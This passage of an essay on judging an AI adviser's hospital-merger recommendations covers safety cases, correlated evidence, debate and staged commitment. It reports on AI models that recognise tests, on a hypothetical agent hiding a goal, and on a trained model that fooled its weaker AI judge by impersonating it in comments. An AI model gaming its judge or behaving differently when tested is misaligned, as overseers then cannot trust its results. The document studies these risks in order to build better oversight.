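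Models that could search the web did better once a dispute had begun. The best one matched the final ruling in 90% of 259 cases. An AI judge might therefore handle disputes cheaply, but the 90% figure measures only agreement with the token holders, who may have been wrong.

Before it files any forecasts, the authority should name someone with no stake in the adviser's score to rule on disputes. If both readings of a claim are reasonable, the authority can publish the score under each. It could instead leave such claims out, but then it should say how many, because disputed claims are often the ones that matter most.

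The adviser should also forecast the event separately from the ruling. Once the memorandum with Iran was public, the price on Polymarket was partly a forecast of how token holders would read the word "permanent", so a health authority would have been wrong to treat it as the chance of lasting peace.

### Approval from both sides

If no measure can settle a dispute, the authority might look for advice that opposed groups both accept. An ordinary average is a bad way to find it, because the larger group dominates. Suppose 800 people who live near the site that would stay open and 200 who live in the far villages rate two memos:

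| Memo | Approval near the site | Approval in the villages | Overall approval | Average of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge the hospitals | 90% | 30% | 78% | 60% |
| Keep both and share a specialist by video | 70% | 66% | 69% | 68% |

The merger memo wins on overall approval, and the other memo wins when each group counts equally. Community Notes, which adds context written by users to posts on the social network X, uses a more elaborate version of this idea. It estimates each rater's viewpoint from past ratings, then models a rating roughly as

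baseline + rater's generosity + note's general appeal + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The last term accounts for approval that comes from one side only. X shows a note if its general appeal is high enough, so a note that only the larger side likes usually isn't shown. The online platform Polis also groups people by how they vote on short statements, and shows which statements the groups agree on and which they disagree on.

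AI systems can go further and write the statement that people are asked to accept. In 2024 Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested one called the Habermas Machine. Members of a small group each write a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts possible group statements, for instance 32, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings like votes to choose the leading statements. Members then rank these themselves and criticise the winner, and the system writes a revised set for a final vote. A round takes about 15 minutes.

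*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. The lead is modest, but the AI took seconds and the human mediators took several minutes. The groups were less divided afterwards. The first statements represented majority and minority views roughly in proportion, while the revised ones gave the minority's views extra weight.

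Whether that extra weight is a fault depends on one's values, and so does the choice of rule for combining the rankings. Suppose three people would rate one statement 9, 9 and 2 out of 10, and another 6, 6 and 6. The first is better if the rule is to maximize the average rating, and the second is better if the rule is to maximize the lowest rating. Experiments with an earlier version of the system used both rules. Choosing between them settles part of the dispute before anyone has written anything.

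A conversation can improve without leading to agreement. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, ran a randomised trial in which an AI assistant suggested messages to one person in a divisive online conversation. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views, but their positions on policy did not change.

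*Habermolt* (2026) proposes having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because many people don't have time to read and reply. An authority that used such a system would need to check the result with the residents themselves, because otherwise it would have only a prediction that they agree.

### Acceptable advice can still be wrong

Cross-group approval is most useful for value disputes. No fact could show that a survival weight of 0.7 is correct, so a weight that both the town and the villages accept may be the best available answer. A plan that both accept is also more likely to stay in place after the next election.

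If both sides accept a factual claim, it probably isn't just what one side wants to believe. For example, villagers who stand to lose their hospital in a merger might still accept the forecast of fewer deaths. But they and the merger's supporters could have read the same mistaken report about ambulance times. The philosopher Volpe, whom *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites, argues that a system built to produce consensus may work against real deliberation. Such a system might settle on "patients deserve safe care close to home", which everyone can sign but which rules out neither option.

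A compromise can be worse than one of the options it replaces. Suppose the two groups agree to keep both hospitals but open their emergency departments on alternate nights, and each group feels it has won something. The adviser forecasts that this plan will score 55 for survival and 60 for access, compared with 60 and 80 for keeping both hospitals fully open. The compromise is worse on both goals, so it is the worse option however the groups weight them.

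The authority could show both groups this comparison and ask them again. If they still prefer alternate nights, they may doubt the forecasts, or they may care about something the two scores leave out, such as treating the towns equally. In the second case, the authority should add what is missing to the list of outcomes and repeat the calculation.

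## What the combined evidence can support in a safety argument

Even if the town and the villages both accept the merger, the health authority still has to decide whether it can rely on the forecasts behind it. Engineers justify relying on a system with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The argument divides this main claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to check against evidence.

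The authority's main claim might be that it can safely act on the adviser's recommendation. One supporting claim would be that the survival forecast is sound. A stand-in can be evidence for that claim only with a second claim that connects the stand-in to the missing outcome. For example, shorter waits support the survival forecast only if the merger affects deaths mainly through waiting times. A safety case that omits this second claim looks stronger than it is.

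| Stand-in | What it measures | What it assumes | Does it work if the adviser is more capable than its assessors? | How a failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored short-range forecasts | Accuracy on questions that resolve soon | The skill carries over to longer and conditional questions | Yes, because events settle the score | Later forecasts score worse, perhaps after the commitment |
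| Early measurements | A change that usually comes before the outcome | The option affects the outcome only through that change | Less well, because the adviser may find ways to improve the measurement alone | The measurement improves but the outcome, years later, does not |
| Conditional markets | What traders expect under each option | The choice itself reveals nothing about the outcome | Partly, but only forecasts for the chosen option get a score | For the rejected option, it never would |
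| Peer prediction | How well one adviser's answers predict another's | Advisers have independent information and do not collude | Perhaps, judging by tests on questions with known answers | It would not, if all the advisers share the mistake |
| Consistency checks | Contradictions between answers | Contradictions are a sign of error | Yes for finding errors, no for confirming answers | A consistent forecast turns out wrong |
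| Expert panels | How good the advice looks to judges | Judges can see the faults that matter | Badly | Judges miss errors that the authority planted |
| Randomised trials | The average effect of having the adviser | Later users and decisions resemble those in the trial | Yes, because nobody has to understand the advice | Results in ordinary use differ from the trial |
| Simulations and backtests | Results in a model or in past cases | The model includes what matters, and the adviser has not seen the answers | Less well, because the adviser may recognise the case or exploit the model's errors | The simulator fails to reproduce known results |
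| Inspection and replay of agent runs | What an agent did, or does when the facts change | The agent behaves the same way when nobody is testing it | Less well, because capable agents often recognise tests | A later review finds harm |
| Approval by opposed groups | Whether people accept a choice | The groups represent the people affected | Yes for values, no for facts | People who were left out object |

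Short-range forecasts and randomised trials remain the most reliable evidence when the adviser is very capable, but neither can show what a particular merger will do over ten years. A panel can consider the whole recommendation, but its verdict depends on abilities the assessors may lack.

Doubts about separate claims also add up. If a safety case needs five independent claims to be true and the authority is 95% sure of each, it can be only 77% sure of all five. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) conjectures that high confidence in even one claim would be very hard to reach if that claim depends on a judgement about future outcomes. It suggests that several different arguments for the same claim might help. Engineers call this a multi-legged argument, and *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims* compares it to building two versions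 of a system so that one can work if the other fails, which is useful only if they do not fail for the same reason.

### Five signals with the same blind spot

Bowkis and colleagues argue that mistakes in combining evidence could make a safety assessment badly wrong even if every piece of evidence is correct. They imagine an AI agent that writes ten papers, each with evidence that the next generation of agents is not pursuing a hidden goal. If the papers are independent, together they make the risk look low. But if all ten assume the same theory of how agents behave, and that theory is wrong, they could all be misleading.

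Such links arise because AI agents share weights and training data, human reviewers share biases, and research projects share methods and assumptions. Some links are easy to see, such as two papers that use the same technique. Others are harder to see, and comparing the papers in pairs may not reveal them. For example, if someone tosses two fair coins and records how each lands and whether they match, any two of those three facts are independent of each other, but together they determine the third.

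Suppose the authority starts with a 10% probability that the survival forecast is sound, which is odds of 1 to 9. It then gets five favourable signals, each three times as likely if the forecast is sound as if it is not. Each independent signal multiplies the odds by 3, so the odds become

(1/9) × 3⁵ = 27

which is a probability of 27/28, or 96%. If all five signals repeat the same information, the authority can multiply only once:

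(1/9) × 3 = 1/3

which is a probability of 25%.

Results from AI judges suggest a point between these two. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, five judges were worth about 1.96 independent ones. Using 1.96 in place of 5 in the calculation gives a probability of 49%, though this is exact only if the signals follow a bell curve and are all equally correlated. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never all be wrong together. Cleverer ways of combining the votes made little difference.

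The authority's five signals might be the adviser's short-range forecasting record, an index of early measurements, a consistency check, a panel's approval and a second AI model's review. These are more varied than five AI judges answering the same question, so they are probably less correlated. But the panel and the second model read the same memo, and the index may rely on the same studies as the memo. Nobody has measured the correlation for a mixture like this, so the authority has no basis for choosing a figure between 25% and 96%.

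An average correlation can also hide the main danger, which is a flaw that none of the checks can detect. Suppose sound forecasts always pass all five checks and unsound ones usually pass each check a third of the time, but one in ten unsound forecasts has a flaw that every check misses, such as leaving out the ambulance journeys. Unsound forecasts will then pass all five checks about 10% of the time, so five passes multiply the odds that a forecast is sound by about 10 instead of 243. The probability that it is sound is then 52%. Any number of further checks that miss the same flaws could not raise this above 53%, so a single check for missing journeys would help far more.

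An ordinary safety case can make this hard to notice because it usually has the form of a tree. *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument* (Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna, 2026) points out that a tree does not show how one factor can weaken several branches. The authority could list the data, models and assumptions beside each signal, then ask what single mistake could have produced all five signals. It would still miss any link that nobody has thought of. Relying on a few key pieces of evidence would simplify the links, but if an AI system picks that evidence, the authority has to trust its choice.

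### From checkable tasks to uncheckable ones

One proposed way past the assessors' limits is generalisation, where developers train an AI system on tasks that people can check and hope that its skill and honesty carry over to tasks that people can't. For example, they might train a system to predict the results of existing honesty tests, then ask it to design a better one. A basic difficulty, according to Bowkis and colleagues, is that if nobody can evaluate the second task, nobody can measure directly whether the skill carried over. Good performance at writing doesn't show that skills carry over to tasks people can't check, because people can judge writing fairly well and train models on those judgements.

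The evidence is encouraging where the second task is also measurable. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. For all ten, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Methods developed on only one benchmark did not generalise, so variety in the training tasks seems to matter. But the researchers deliberately chose failures that benchmarks can measure, and left out hard-to-supervise tasks.

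Results have been worse in tests with more realistic obstacles. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tried to get truthful judgements from language models using either labels for easy tasks or no labels. None of the methods was reliable. When the task was to say whether political statements were true, most methods classified them by political leaning instead. On a mix of mathematical solutions and political value claims, many methods assigned at least as much confidence to the value claims as to the mathematics, and one marked every liberal answer as correct.

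The models in those tests were old and fairly small, and the researchers did not try every kind of training. Their warning about silent failure still applies to newer models, because a method can do well on every question with a known answer and still fail on the questions people need it for.

The authority can partly test whether the adviser's record generalises to harder questions. It could use the record on easy questions to predict the adviser's scores on harder ones whose outcomes are already known, then compare the prediction with the actual scores. An inaccurate prediction would be a good reason not to extend the record to the merger, while an accurate one would support extending it to questions slightly harder than those in the test.

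### Helping people to judge

The other proposal is to use AI to improve the judges. In its simplest form, this means breaking a hard question into parts that people can check. This works well for journey times and rotas, but some parts will still need judgement, such as how far a study of city hospitals applies to a rural region. Somebody also has to combine the answers, and their uncertainties may be correlated.

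In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge chooses between them. Its proponents hope that refuting a lie is easier than defending one. Researchers usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for one answer, which may be wrong.

People seem to judge better after a debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate raised people's accuracy on disputed claims about COVID-19 from 63.2% to 70.1%. A single adviser who disagreed with a person's initial view lowered accuracy from 62.8% to 58.7%.

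*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used less familiar scientific topics, such as mirror life, and selected people so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with a single adviser fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its improvement may be a return towards the average. The groups had roughly 100 people each, and the final gap between them could be due to chance. Confident judges were more accurate, but those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were still wrong a quarter of the time.

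AI judges benefited less consistently. In the same study, debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) paired stronger debaters with weaker judges on programming and logic problems, and debate helped in three of five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A single critique worked about as well as a longer exchange. The paper also cites a 2025 study in which debate did better than three other forms of oversight, but all four became less successful as the supervised system grew stronger.

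Debate can also help during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems using the verdicts of a weaker AI judge. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, for instance by adding comments that impersonated it, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% before falling. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so the critic closed 45% of the gap. But the researchers had to limit the length of the critiques, because otherwise the critic won almost every time by writing long ones. They have not tested the method on fuzzy tasks.

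In all these experiments the researchers knew the right answers, even though the judges did not, but nobody knows the right answer for the merger. Debate seems most useful when a critic can point to something the judge can verify, so the authority should ask a second model for one independent critique of the memo and have staff check each objection. But neither side of a debate can show a judge whether a merger would prevent the 60 deaths.

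### Experiments and arguments

Some of the evidence for trusting an AI system is much easier to judge than the rest. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes empirical research from what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy and forecasts of the distant future. People can judge empirical work much as they judge ordinary science, by repeating experiments and testing predictions, and they have a good record of doing so. They can judge conceptual work only by thinking and arguing, without ever seeing the answer, and experts in these fields tend to keep disagreeing.

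Carlsmith is therefore fairly optimistic about using AI for empirical safety research, which could then test ways of judging conceptual work. He accepts that a safety case is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. In the hospital memo, the journey times are an empirical question, but whether the combined evidence justifies closing a hospital is partly a conceptual one.

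Bowkis and colleagues reply that safety researchers working on very capable systems may not be able to learn from mistakes safely, as ordinary scientists can. Researchers can repeat an experiment on a weak model as often as they like, but they still have to judge whether the result applies to a much stronger one.

Carlsmith's distinction seems right for the experiments, and the reply seems right for that last judgement. How much the disagreement matters depends on how far each new system goes beyond those researchers have already tested. The authority is in an easier position than a developer of superintelligent AI, because the region as a whole would survive a bad merger. It still gets only one attempt, so it has good reason to merge in stages.

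### Committing in stages

An assessor who can't get better evidence can still reduce how much depends on it. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that keeping an option open has an extra value when one choice is irreversible and waiting may bring new information. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* defines this value as

expected result of waiting − expected result of the better immediate choice

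Suppose there is a 60% chance that the merger would save 60 lives over ten years and a 40% chance that it would cost 50. Merging now saves 16 lives on average:

0.6 × 60 − 0.4 × 50 = 16

Keeping both hospitals for good is the baseline, at 0. Now suppose the authority could run a one-year pilot that showed for certain which case was true. It would merge only in the good case, and would lose a tenth of the benefit through the delay:

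0.6 × 54 = 32.4

Waiting would therefore be worth 16.4 lives. A real pilot will sometimes mislead. If it gives the right answer 80% of the time in either case, and the authority follows it, the expected result is

0.6 × 0.8 × 54 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 45 = 22.3

so waiting is still worth about 6 lives. If the pilot is right less than about 67% of the time, merging at once is better. A pilot is another stand-in, and a bad one can cost more than it teaches. The OECD makes the same point about delay in general: it brings no gain if further information can't reduce the uncertainty. Delay can also do irreversible harm of its own, as it may with climate change.

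The authority could divide the merger into four stages:

1. Advertise the night specialist posts and see how many suitable people would accept.
2. For a year, take patients with suspected heart attacks and strokes to one hospital, but keep both emergency departments open.
3. Move the remaining emergency services, but keep the second building and its equipment ready to reopen.
4. Sell the building.

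Before each stage, the board should write down which results would make it stop. It should also check that the stage is reversible. Staff at the second hospital may start to leave as soon as the pilot begins, which would make it hard for the authority to go back. A one-year pilot also cannot reveal effects that take five years to appear.

The authority can also limit what the AI system may decide. It might let the system adjust ambulance schedules, which staff can change back the next day, but leave every stage of the merger to the board. If the system makes n independent decisions without a serious error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 300 schedule changes without a serious error, the rate could still be about 1 in 100. That rate may be acceptable for schedules, but the record is no evidence of how well the system would handle closing a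 hospital. The authority can widen the limits as the record grows, and should tighten them when the developer replaces the model.

### What the authority may claim about the adviser

Suppose all the checks go well, including the first two stages. The authority can then make some claims about the adviser and its memo, but not others that sound similar:

| Evidence | The authority may claim | It may not claim |
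|---|---|---|
| Staff checked six facts | Those six facts are correct | The rest of the memo is accurate |
| The adviser has a good record on short-range forecasts | This version forecasts similar questions well | It forecasts ten-year effects equally well, or the next version will |
| Staff changed the facts and the order of the options | The recommendation depends on journey times and patient numbers, and not on the order | It changes at the right distance |
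| Judges found most of the planted errors, but no serious fault in the memo | The memo probably has no serious fault of the kinds planted | The memo has no serious fault |
| Five signals are favourable | The survival forecast is more credible than before | It is 96% likely to be sound |
| The board compared survival with access | On these forecasts, merging is better if survival gets more than 0.8 of the weight | Merging is better whatever people value |
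| The pilot met its targets | One hospital treated the region's heart attack and stroke patients for a year and met those targets | The full merger will prevent 60 deaths |

These claims justify using the adviser to find options, make forecasts and plan the reversible stages, with staff checking what they can. They do not justify letting it decide on the merger, even if it knows far more about hospitals than anyone on the board. The evidence also cannot establish that the board should sell the building. The board may still decide to sell, but it should tell residents that this is its own judgement under uncertainty, not something the adviser has proved.

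If the region merges its hospitals and counts 900 deaths ten years later, the authority may claim that a forecast of 900 was accurate, but it still cannot claim that the merger saved 60 lives.
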